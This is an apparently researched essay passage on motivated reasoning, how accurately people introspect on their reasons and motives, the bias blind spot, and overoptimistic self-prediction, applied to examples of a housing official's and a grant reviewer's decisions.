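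Thaler ran this experiment with about 1,000 Americans on nine political topics, including gun laws, climate change and racial discrimination. On average, they thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true if it suited their party than if it didn't. The effect was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics individually. On neutral topics, people's trust fell in between. They also trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that corrected those errors. Thaler registered his predictions before repeating the experiment on new people a year later, and got similar results.

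This is strong evidence that motives can distort judgement even when prior beliefs cannot explain the difference, but the distortion is moderate. If people's trust averaged 50%, a 9-point gap would mean 54.5% for a welcome message and 45.5% for an unwelcome one. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 to 1 would justify the same difference. The experiment works only for questions with numerical answers that the researcher knows, so nobody could use it to check whether an applicant for housing had made "reasonable efforts".

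Little and Nunnari use a test that does not require people to state their prior beliefs as numbers. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which people receive information should not affect their final beliefs. But people who learn that their party supports a proposal may then want it to be good, which may change how they treat later information. So Little and Nunnari varied when participants learned who had endorsed real ballot proposals. The foundation could similarly show Nora the pilot data before or after Paul's name. If her final score depended on the order, his laboratory's record alone could not explain the difference. However, the order could also matter because an honest reviewer forgot or skimmed whatever came last.

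Some psychologists dispute that beliefs that lean towards what people want must be irrational. *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"* (Borghi and Shankar, 2025) describes a proposal by Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024), who ran five experiments on wishful thinking and suggest that people treat feeling better or worse than they expected as information. Wishful thinking can fit Bayes' rule, on their account, once we include this information. That may be how it works, but someone can follow the rule correctly and still be wrong about what her feelings indicate. For example, Tom can't tell from his relief at a generous expense claim whether he added it up correctly.

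Not every benefit produces a bias. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) found that people expect good news about the world to make others happier, but did not find that people distort their beliefs towards such news. A test that removes the wrong benefit could therefore make a biased person look honest. For example, the shorter approval form might not change the official's Friday refusals because she really wants to be known in the office as hard to fool.

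## How well people can report their own motives and reasons

If the official could say accurately why she refused people, the housing office would not have to test one possible motive after another. She would have an answer if asked. She might say that she refused one applicant on a Friday because he had a sister nearby and no letter showing that he had asked his sister for a room. Psychologists have argued for half a century about whether people find such answers through introspection or infer them much as a stranger would.

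### Reasons that people infer

The modern dispute began with Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

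In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example they thought of from a given category. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but explained their answers by saying that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box.

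People can miss what influenced them, and they can also report influences that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise did not lower their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said that it had.

Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more witnesses are present. They asked participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had affected them, and the participants always said no. So someone who means well but fails to help can be sincerely mistaken about why.

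The other finding comes from students who watched a filmed interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the cold version mostly found his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, though these were essentially the same in both. They said these features had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike had made the features irritating. Nora could make the same mistake if she thinks she dislikes Paul because his proposals are careless.

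Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such judgements, rather than by observing the actual causes. For example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties and checked that his worst enemies were not at this one.

If so, a stranger should be able to guess someone's reasons about as well as that person can report them. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected their judgements. Observers who had not read the file guessed how such facts would affect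 someone's judgements. The table shows correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Quality judged | Women's reports compared with the real effects | Women's reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows which facts ought to matter, and the observers were just as accurate there. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a correct report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

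On their account, the official would probably be right about how she uses the income limit, because she knows from the rules which facts count. She would be less likely to notice that the previous file had affected her decision, since the order of the files doesn't seem like a reason to refuse anyone.

### Objections to the experiments

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The experiments also did not rule out that people could sometimes observe their own reasoning, for instance if someone told them beforehand to pay attention to it.

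More generally, a difference between groups does not show which individuals were affected. Suppose the four pairs of stockings, from left to right, attracted 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the shoppers. If position had no effect, each pair would have attracted about 25%. Position needed to change only about 20% of the choices to produce this difference, or ten out of 52, so the other 42 shoppers could have been right to deny that it affected them. But anyone who said she chose her pair for its finer knit was still wrong, because all four had the same knit.

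A reader made this objection in a comment on *The limits of introspection*, a 2011 forum post summarising the research. The comment was about an older experiment in which people who took a dummy pill that they believed would cause palpitations tolerated electric shocks four times as strong as other people did. Only three of the 12 who took the pill connected their tolerance with it, and the reader wondered whether those three were the only ones affected. If the fourfold difference is an average, those three would have had to tolerate shocks 13 times as strong as normal, which is hard to believe. The objection is sound in general, but in this experiment some of the other nine were probably affected without realising it.

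For the word pairs, Nisbett and Wilson did compare the number of students who reported an influence with their own estimate of how many had been influenced. Depending on the word, the number reporting an influence was between 0% and 244% of the estimate. This suggests that the reports were guesses, but the estimates are imprecise because they rest on so few students. If half of the 81 students learned each pair, a rise from 10% to 20% means only about four were influenced per word.

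The job-applicant results are also less certain than they seem, because each correlation compares averages for only five facts. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.14 therefore runs from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averages can also hide what individuals know. If the spilled coffee made some women like the applicant more and others like her less, and each woman knew which, the average report and the average effect could both be close to zero. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the women did have some access to their reasons.

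*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tests whether people know what caused a decision, which is different from introspecting on the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she compared the fabrics and settled on the last pair, without knowing why the last pair seemed better. So the experiment may not justify the broadest conclusions people have drawn from it about introspection. The distinction doesn't help the official much, because she needs to know whether her wish to go home caused some of her refusals.

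### Defending a choice they did not make

If people infer their reasons, they should be able to give reasons for choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, he secretly handed them the other photograph.

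Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned only afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Independent raters found that participants explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. Some of the explanations could not have been the original reasons. For example, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say he preferred the dark hair of the woman he was then shown. A few others clearly described the face originally chosen, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

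This effect, called *choice blindness*, shows that a confident, detailed explanation may be false, and that the person giving it may not notice. It doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons. Someone may have a real reason for preferring a face, forget it within seconds, and assume the photograph in her hand is the one she chose.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) examined moral opinions, which people might be expected to know better than their taste in strangers' faces. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some rated general principles, and others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. A concealed strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged,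 so someone who had strongly opposed monitoring now appeared to support it. The researchers asked participants to read these statements aloud and explain their ratings.

Participants corrected slightly less than half of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the statement. 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants were more likely to notice when a more extreme rating was reversed, but they still missed about a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than the others.

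Some participants may have gone along with the altered form out of politeness. The researchers tried to prevent this by making corrections easy and asking several times afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. They also point out that people seemed surprised to learn about the trick. But discussing a short survey with a stranger in a park is not much like defending a position at work, and participants had little to lose by agreeing with what seemed to be their own answers.

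The result matters for anyone reviewing old decisions. Suppose a clerk records an official's March approval as a refusal. When the official rereads the file in December, she may find good reasons for refusing and mistake them for her reasons in March. So even if she can defend nearly all her decisions, that is weak evidence that she made them for the reasons she now gives.

### Checking reports against 100 choices

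The best evidence that people do know their reasons comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options differed in nine features, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature and what method they had used to choose.

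To find out how people had really chosen, the researchers fitted mathematical models to their choices. In the most thorough method, a person scores each option by multiplying its rating on every feature by the weight of that feature and adding up the results:

value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Suppose someone choosing a home cares only about size (weight 0.75) and the kitchen (weight 0.20). A large home with a poor kitchen might rate 0.9 for size and 0.2 for the kitchen, for a value of 0.715. A smaller home that rates 0.4 and 1.0 has a value of 0.5, so she should choose the large one. An observer can infer little about her weights from one choice, but can narrow them down considerably from 100.

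People also take shortcuts, and the models included three: choosing by a single feature, giving equal weight to every feature that matters, and noting which option is better on each feature but not by how much. Only 40% of participants used the thorough method. Earlier researchers assumed everyone did, so they may have marked accurate reports as wrong.

To test whether participants were only inferring their reasons, the researchers showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid observers according to how accurately they worked out that participant's weights and method.

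| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reported and actual weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same correlation for paid observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Participants who named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have identified the whole method only about 17% of the time. In the studies of homes, about half of the participants had used a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these participants lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82.

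These results fit Nisbett and Wilson's prediction that people would report causes accurately when the causes were obvious and plausible, since a table of nine features makes them very obvious. But Nisbett and Wilson also predicted that observers would do equally well, and the observers did worse, even though they saw the same choices and were the only ones with money at stake. Morris and colleagues think the participants' advantage probably came from introspection, though they can't rule out that participants used other private knowledge, such as memories of homes they had rented.

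The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. These experts expected a much lower correlation for the weights, 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. But the experts were right about the method, predicting on average that 36% of people would name it correctly.

Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. None of the questionnaires about introspection and insight predicted who would be accurate, and neither did experience of choosing homes or films. So if the official feels she understands herself well, she has no good reason to think she is one of the accurate people.

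Morris and colleagues warn that the choices in their study were artificial and had low stakes, and that people may be less accurate when they have a motive to stay ignorant of their biases. The researchers also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which the official probably did not do in March. And they asked only about features shown on the screen, so a participant could accurately report how she weighed size and traffic without realising that she tended to choose whichever home was on the right. The two bodies of research are therefore more compatible than they first appear, since people may know how they weigh the factors they consider and still miss other influences on their choices.

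The official needs to know about exactly this kind of influence. Suppose eight proper considerations affect her decisions, with weights from 0.9 down to 0.2 in steps of 0.1, and her wish to go home has a weight of 0.3. She reports the eight weights perfectly but says the wish has no weight. The correlation between her reported and actual weights is still 0.95, higher than the average in any of the studies, even though she misses the only influence that should not be there.

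In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) applied the weight-reporting method to two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They trained the models on example choices that followed randomly generated weights, without stating the weights. The weights the models then reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights their choices revealed, and further training on accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. The researchers take no position on whether this is introspection, because the initial training may simply have taught the models to give matching reports.

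### Motives that fall short of people's own standards

Reporting how much you care about other people can be embarrassing, unlike reporting how much you care about a kitchen. In *Self-inferred desires to benefit self and other*, Carlson, Yu and Crockett (2020) had 71 people choose repeatedly between money for themselves and money for a charity. Participants were very confident about how strongly they wanted each outcome, and their reports tracked the strength of the desires their choices revealed.

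Ryan Carlson and others then tested such reports much more thoroughly in five experiments with 2,191 people, published as *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023). They compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. The two were strongly correlated, and people reported their own motives more accurately than observers could infer them. When the researchers changed how much people wanted to benefit others, the reports changed accordingly, which is hard to explain if people were only repeating a fixed, flattering idea of themselves.

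But in the experiments, people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to distort how much they wanted to help others. (Carlson and others have found a similar distortion in people's memories of selfish choices.) This fits Butler's observation that someone can be biased about one passion and judge fairly about everything else.

When estimating wrongdoing, this bias matters more than the overall accuracy of self-reports. Suppose 100 officials each say whether they care about applicants as much as they think they should, and that 80 do and 20 don't. All of the 80 report this correctly, but half of the 20 say they care enough. Then 90 of the 100 reports are correct, but only 10 officials say they don't care enough, which is half the true number.

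| | Say they care enough | Say they fall short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do care enough | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Fall short | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Although 90% of the reports are correct, using them to estimate how many officials fall short would give 10% when the true figure is 20%. Raising the estimate by a tenth to allow for the 10% of reports that are wrong would give only 11%. To correct it properly, we would need to know how often people who fall short admit it, which we can't work out from overall accuracy alone.

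The problem would be worse if fewer officials fell short. If only four of the 100 did and two of them admitted it, 98% of the reports would be correct, but the estimate would still be half the true figure. A study can therefore find that people know their motives very well even though their reports leave out many of the selfish ones.

The example is simplified. The experiments measured how strongly people wanted things, not whether they admitted to a failing, and the figure of one half is invented. It is also hard to know whether people who distort such reports have misled themselves or want to impress the researchers. But in either case, the official's own estimate would be too low if her records contained the same distorted account.

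The bias also depends on people failing to meet their own standards. A man who thinks he owes strangers nothing might accurately report that he gives little to charity because he doesn't care. A well-intentioned person who gives the same amount but thinks she ought to give more has a reason to see her motives as better than they are. Caring about acting rightly could therefore make some self-reports less accurate, though it may also make people look harder for their mistakes.

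An accurate report of a motive may not show how the motive affected the person's behaviour. In these experiments, people reported how much they wanted money for themselves or for others, and their reports could be checked against their choices. Nora could report just as accurately that she wants Paul to fail and still not know whether this affected her review. People also recognise this kind of influence more readily in others than in themselves.

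### Knowing what one weighed and knowing whether it was right

Even if the official could perfectly report her motives and the weight she gave each factor, she would still miss her honest errors. When she misread the payslip, she may have given income the weight the rules require. Her mistake was about the applicant's income, so a correct account of her reasoning would include the wrong figure without showing that it was wrong.

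The weight she gives a reason can also be wrong. Suppose she knows from introspection that she treats a missing letter from a relative as a strong reason to refuse. Introspection can't establish whether she should, because that depends on what the rules say, how often honest applicants can't get such letters, and whether the rules are fair.

Accurate reports of weights are still useful because other people can check them. The official might say that a missing letter usually decides the matter for her, and her manager might know that many relatives refuse to write one for fear of losing their own tenancies. The office could then re-examine every refusal that depended on a missing letter, including those she was sure were right. But this works only if she describes her method correctly, and in the studies of homes and films, between half and two thirds of people described at least part of their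 method incorrectly.

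## How people judge their own bias and future conduct against other people's

Suppose the housing office tells its officials that people in their job tend to refuse more applicants late on Fridays. It then asks each official how much this tendency affects her and how much it affects her colleagues. Most would probably say it affects their colleagues more. Psychologists have often found this pattern, and people make related mistakes when they predict how well they will behave or rate their own honesty.

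### Looking inward for bias

The *bias blind spot* is people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named it in 2002. They had people read short descriptions of biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and rate how prone they and others were to each one. Students rated themselves less prone than the average American and the other students in their seminar. Travellers at an airport rated themselves less prone than the other people there that day.

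*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) describes another experiment, in which people took a supposed test of social intelligence. Those told they had done well thought the test was more valid than those told they had done badly did. When the researchers explained this bias, participants were more willing to admit that it might have affected a fellow participant than that it had affected them.

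Her main explanation is that people check themselves for bias by introspection. They search their thoughts and motives, find nothing suspicious, and conclude they are unbiased. They can't search other people's minds, so they judge others by their behaviour and by what they know about people in general. For example, doctors recognise that gifts from drug companies influence other doctors but think they themselves resist. A doctor who looks back on a prescription may remember thinking about the patient and not the gift, but the gift could have influenced her without her thinking about it.

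If people usually can't notice their own bias, finding none is very weak evidence that they are unbiased. Suppose the official rationalised 70 of her 1,000 decisions, and that through introspection she detects one in ten of those and never suspects an honest one. She will catch seven, and 63 of the remaining 993 decisions will still be rationalised. That is 6.3%, compared with 7% before she looked.

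People also seem to trust their own introspection more than other people's. According to Pronin, they show the blind spot even when researchers give them a detailed account of another person's thoughts. In one study, teaching people how little introspection reveals about bias eliminated the blind spot, though Pronin left open whether they would then correct for their biases.

In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated the rating study with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, after registering their predictions. In the largest sample, Americans rated their own susceptibility to bias at 4.7 out of 9 on average, and the average American's at 6.5. Across all samples, the gap was about one standard deviation, slightly larger than the original study's 0.86.

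One result did not replicate. The original researchers found no gap for shortcomings that people can easily notice in themselves, such as procrastinating or being afraid of public speaking, which supported their explanation. Chandrashekar and colleagues did find a gap for these shortcomings, about a third as large as the one for biases. People seem to have more trouble seeing flaws that are hidden from introspection, but some of the blind spot seems to be ordinary self-flattery.

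Warning people about self-flattery made little difference. The Americans in the largest sample also compared themselves with the average American on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and then read that most people rate themselves too favourably. Only 18% accepted that objective measures would be less favourable than their own ratings. Some of the others were right, but the group had rated itself well above average, so probably more than 18% had rated themselves too favourably.

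The ratings alone can't show whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. Pronin writes that both happen. In one study she describes, students said payment would affect their peers' decisions to give blood but not their own, and they overestimated how much self-interest mattered to their peers.

### Testing the explanations

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested three explanations for the blind spot in two experiments with 1,057 people. They found it for every bias they asked about, but it was less than half as large as in the 2021 replication.

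Mandel and colleagues rejected the explanation that people with a large blind spot really are less biased than others, because participants who claimed a larger advantage over other people on a bias generally showed just as much of it as those who claimed a smaller one. They were tested with tasks designed to bring out six of the biases, and the only exception was the halo effect, which is letting one good quality colour one's view of the other qualities. Participants who did better on a reasoning test did tend to claim a larger advantage.

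Mandel's results gave Pronin's explanation only a little more support. Pronin and Matthew Kugler had found that people relied more on introspection when judging themselves and more on how people generally behave when judging others. Mandel's participants said they relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. How much they favoured introspection when judging themselves explained only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot.

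This is weaker evidence against Pronin's account than it seems. If nearly everyone overvalues introspection to a similar degree, overvaluing it could cause the blind spot without explaining why some people have a larger one. The test also relied on participants to report how they had reached their judgements, and people are often wrong about that.

The best-supported explanation is that the blind spot comes largely from how people interpret the questionnaire. Participants read that people in general show a certain bias and then rate the average respondent, so they give a high rating. They have read nothing comparable about themselves. In the first experiment, 74% of participants gave others an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, while 50% gave themselves one. Self-ratings also varied more, as this explanation predicts.

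However, any reason for thinking others are more biased will lead more people to rate others above the midpoint. A better test would be to vary the questionnaire's description of people in general. Mandel and colleagues also point out that participants in one of the 2002 studies rated a parent about as unbiased as themselves. This fits their explanation, because participants knew a lot about that parent, but people may also be reluctant to call their parents biased.

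Even if the explanation is correct, the official shouldn't ignore what she was told about Fridays. Because she is an official, a general statement about officials makes it more likely that she is affected, though it doesn't prove that she is.

### Predicting one's own good deeds

People who think they are kinder than their peers could be overestimating themselves or underestimating others. To find out which, Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked students what they would do in a situation that called for generosity, and what their peers would do. They then observed what students did when the situation was real.

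In the charity study, 83% of students said they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming American Cancer Society drive, and they expected 56% of their peers to buy one. Only 43% did, so the students had overestimated their peers by 13 percentage points and themselves by 40. The table also includes results from *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) and *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (Cornell University News Service, 2001).

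| Situation | Prediction for self | Prediction for others | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a game when betrayal paid more | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Donating part of a $5 fee | about $2.44 | about $1.80 | $1.53 |

In every row, the prediction for others was closer to what happened. The evidence in the last row is thin because only 13 students faced the real choice, calculated from their total donation of $19.89 and average of $1.53. The people who predicted the 67% for voting each knew a few facts about a particular student, such as how interested she was in the election, so that figure is not purely a guess about students in general.

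In another of these experiments, students could take on a tedious task or leave it to someone else and do an easier one. Many predicted that they would take the tedious task, particularly if the other person was a 10-year-old girl who would struggle with it. Most of those who had to choose took the easier one, and they were just as likely to leave the tedious task to the girl as to another student.

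These were students at one American university, and the error may be smaller elsewhere. Dunning describes a study in which children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give to other children. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had predicted. Both groups predicted their peers' behavior accurately.

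### Why the guess about others was better

Students predicted their peers better than themselves, although they knew much more about themselves. Much of what they knew was about their own intentions. A student who meant to buy a daffodil could not foresee that she would be late for class or have no change that day. She knew little about other students' intentions, so she had to predict their behavior from how people usually behave. Epley and Dunning found that people readily used base rates to predict others but were unwilling to use them to predict themselves.

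Emily Balcetis and Dunning tested whether people understand how much circumstances affect behavior. They asked students whether they would help someone who had spilled a box of jigsaw pieces, when alone or when sitting in a group of three.

| | Would help when alone | Would help in a group | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for self | about 90% | about 90% | about 0 points |
| Prediction for others | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
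| What people did | 50% | 23% | 27 points |

The students overestimated how likely everyone was to help, including themselves. They correctly expected other people to help much less in a group, but thought that being in a group would not change their own behavior. A student who had predicted her own behavior from what she expected of other people would still have overestimated her chance of helping, but by much less.

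Thinking harder about what could go wrong is not enough to make people's predictions of their own behavior accurate. Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, asked shoppers leaving a hardware store whether they would finish their project within 30 days, and had some of them first consider likely obstacles and other demands on their time. They found that people acknowledged such obstacles but still based their predictions too heavily on how strongly they intended to do the job.

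Earlier experiments by Derek Koehler and Connie Poon showed that people can rely too much on their intentions when predicting what they will do. They asked people how likely they were to take part in an online survey for a student's research project. Telling people that their help was crucial strengthened their intention to take part and raised their predictions, but had little effect on how many took part. A reminder just before the survey hardly affected predictions but substantially increased participation. If the official resolves to be fairer on Fridays, she will probably expect a larger improvement than she achieves. She may also underestimate how much a checklist on her desk would help.

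People's predictions about themselves still help show who is more likely to act well. In one of the voting studies, these predictions correlated at 0.51 with whether people voted. However, predictions by strangers who had just five facts about a person's view of the election were almost as accurate, at 0.48. People can know something about how they differ from others and still be far too optimistic about how often they will act well.

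The best approach is to start from the base rate and adjust it. Of every 83 students who predicted they would buy a daffodil, at most 43 (52%) did so, and that assumes every buyer had predicted it. A student who is sure she will buy one should therefore put the chance at no more than about half, unless she has reason to think her confidence is a better guide than other people's.

The same approach would have helped the official in December. Her actual error rate was 6%, so the office's audited base rate of 8% would have been off by 2 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for her own estimate of 1.2%.

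This works only if the base rate is roughly right, and guesses at it can be badly wrong. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*, reports on 11 experiments by Jareef Martuza, Helge Thorbjørnsen and Hallgeir Sjåstad in which people could lie anonymously for small sums. Participants' estimates of how many others would lie were 13.6 percentage points too high on average. In a later study, professional managers guessed that 55% of people would cheat in a die-rolling game, when about 30% did. The students in the charity study were wrong by a similar amount in the opposite direction, expecting their peers to behave better than they did. So the official would do better to ask for the audit figures than to guess how often her colleagues act wrongly.

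### Predictions that are too pessimistic

People sometimes behave better than they predict. *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* reports an experiment in which some people had a chance to cheat on a maths task and others predicted whether they themselves would cheat. Those who had the chance cheated significantly less than the others predicted. They were also more physically aroused, on measures including skin response, and this arousal statistically accounted for the difference.

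Urban (2024), in *Published in JESP*, summarises a preregistered replication by Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad. They ran the maths task online with samples from the general population, 1,839 people in Canada and 1,381 in the United States. Both times, people who did the task cheated much less than other participants had predicted for themselves. This overestimate disappeared when the researchers used a different cheating task in the Canadian experiment. In both countries, people still expected others to cheat much more than they would themselves.

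Predictions can therefore err in either direction, and psychologists don't yet know exactly when each error occurs. People may underestimate whatever will hold them back at the time, which could be inconvenience when they plan to do something good and nerves when they imagine doing something bad. If so, the official may be less likely than she thinks to commit an obvious fraud and more likely than she thinks to neglect a tedious duty.

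### Feeling morally superior

In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) asked Americans recruited online to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, using a seven-point scale. On average, participants gave themselves 5.9 for honesty and 6.1 for trustworthiness, and gave the average person 4.4 and 4.3.

Part of the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate others can be reasonable. We know less about other people than about ourselves, so it makes sense to rate them closer to the middle of the scale. But nearly everyone in Tappin and McKay's study described themselves as honest and fair, so each person's self-rating was good evidence of how others would rate themselves. Tappin and McKay used this similarity to calculate the largest gap that uncertainty about others could justify. Of the 270 people in the main analysis, 90% rated their own morality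 more favourably than this allowed. The share was 81% for competence and drive, and 50% for sociability.

This shows that people treat their own claims to virtue differently from everyone else's. It doesn't show that they are less honest than they think, because the calculation compares ratings with other ratings, not with behaviour. If most people exaggerate their honesty, a 4.4 for the average person might be more accurate than the 5.9 people give themselves.

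Constantine Sedikides and colleagues (2014), in *Behind bars but above the bar*, also asked prisoners in England to compare themselves with the average prisoner and with the average member of the community. The prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on traits such as kindness and honesty, and as equal on being law-abiding. It is hard to believe that convicted offenders are as law-abiding as everyone else, though some of them may well have been kinder than average, since people are not imprisoned for being unkind.

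Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* describes experiments by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley which suggest that people mainly feel less evil than others, rather than holier. If so, the official may not think she is unusually generous to applicants, but she will still be confident that she is less likely than her colleagues to treat them unfairly, which is the belief that matters for an error rate.

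In *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, Tappin and McKay found that people who felt more morally superior were no more trusting, trustworthy or fair than other participants. They ran two preregistered studies with more than 800 people each. In one, a participant received 20 cents and could send any of it to a stranger. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the stranger decided how much to return. In the other, a participant divided 30 cents with a stranger who had no say.

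Tappin and McKay designed the studies to detect a correlation of 0.15, so they could have missed a weaker one. The stakes were also tiny, and someone who keeps 30 cents may think, perhaps correctly, that she has done nothing wrong. Still, if feeling superior predicts behavior so poorly, the official should keep her estimate for herself close to the office's 8%, even if she feels fairer than her colleagues.

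### When most people can rightly rate themselves above the median

Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra proved in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that 80% of a group can rationally say they are better than the median member. Only half of the group can be above the median, but people seldom know exactly where they rank. A sensible person will say she is above it if she thinks this more likely than not, and far more than half of the group can have good reason to think so.

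Suppose 100 officials know that half of them are more careful than the other half, but at first none has any idea which half they are in. During the year, the appeal board reprimands 20 officials, all from the less careful half.

| | More careful half | Less careful half | Chance of being in the more careful half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprimanded | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Not reprimanded | 50 | 30 | 62.5% |

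Of the 80 officials who escaped a reprimand, 50 are in the more careful half, so each of the 80 should think she is probably in that half. 80% of the officials therefore rate themselves above the median without making a mistake in reasoning.

If everyone starts from the same correct view of the group and updates it by Bayes' rule, the chances that people give themselves of being in the top half must average 50%, as they do here (0.8 × 62.5% + 0.2 × 0% = 50%). Most people can rate their chances a little above 50% only if a few rate theirs far below it. This happens when most people get weak good news and a few get strong bad news. Moral feedback is often like this, because most people go for years without anyone proving that they treated someone badly.

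By the same reasoning, no more than 20% of people can rationally say that they are probably in the top 10%. Anyone who says this must think the chance is at least 50%, and people's chances of being in the top 10% have to average 10% across the group.

Moore and Small (2007) found that people think they are above average on easy tasks and below average on difficult ones. On an easy task, a person knows that she did well but is less sure about everyone else, so she guesses that they did worse. Giving people accurate information about their own performance strengthened this effect, and giving them accurate information about others' performance weakened it. Most people find it easy not to steal from their neighbours, so they could feel unusually honest for the same reason.

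The proof does not explain all the findings on moral superiority. It assumes that people accept bad news about themselves, and a criminal conviction is bad news about how law-abiding someone is. It also does not apply to Epley and Dunning's daffodil study, which compared predictions with what people did rather than with a ranking. In later experiments with stricter tests, Benoît, Dubra and Don Moore found that people taking easy quizzes still ranked themselves higher than a rational group could.

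Ranking also answers a different question from the one the official asked in December. Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish overestimating one's performance from overestimating one's position relative to others. The official greatly overestimated her accuracy, but she would have been right to think she was more accurate than her average colleague.

### Aiming to be about as good as everyone else

Other people's behavior is evidence of how someone is likely to behave, and Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (2019) that it also determines how good most people try to be. On his view, they notice how their peers behave and aim to be about as good, neither much better nor much worse, rather than good by any fixed standard. He thinks this is somewhat bad, though not terrible, and rejects the usual excuses for it, including the complaint that it would be unfair to have to do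 more than others do.

If he is right, people can feel satisfied with their conduct whatever their error rate is. An official who aims to be as careful as her colleagues will think she has met her standard whether her office gets 8% or 20% of its decisions wrong, and she may be correct in both cases.

Schwitzgebel's claim can be reconciled with the evidence that most people think they are morally better than average if people underestimate how moral their peers are. Suppose an official claims an hour she didn't work on four days a month. She believes a typical colleague does so on five days, but the true figure is three. She has aimed for roughly the middle and feels slightly more honest than average, when she is actually less honest. Such a mistake is plausible, since participants in experiments by Martuza and his colleagues thought lying was much more common than it was.

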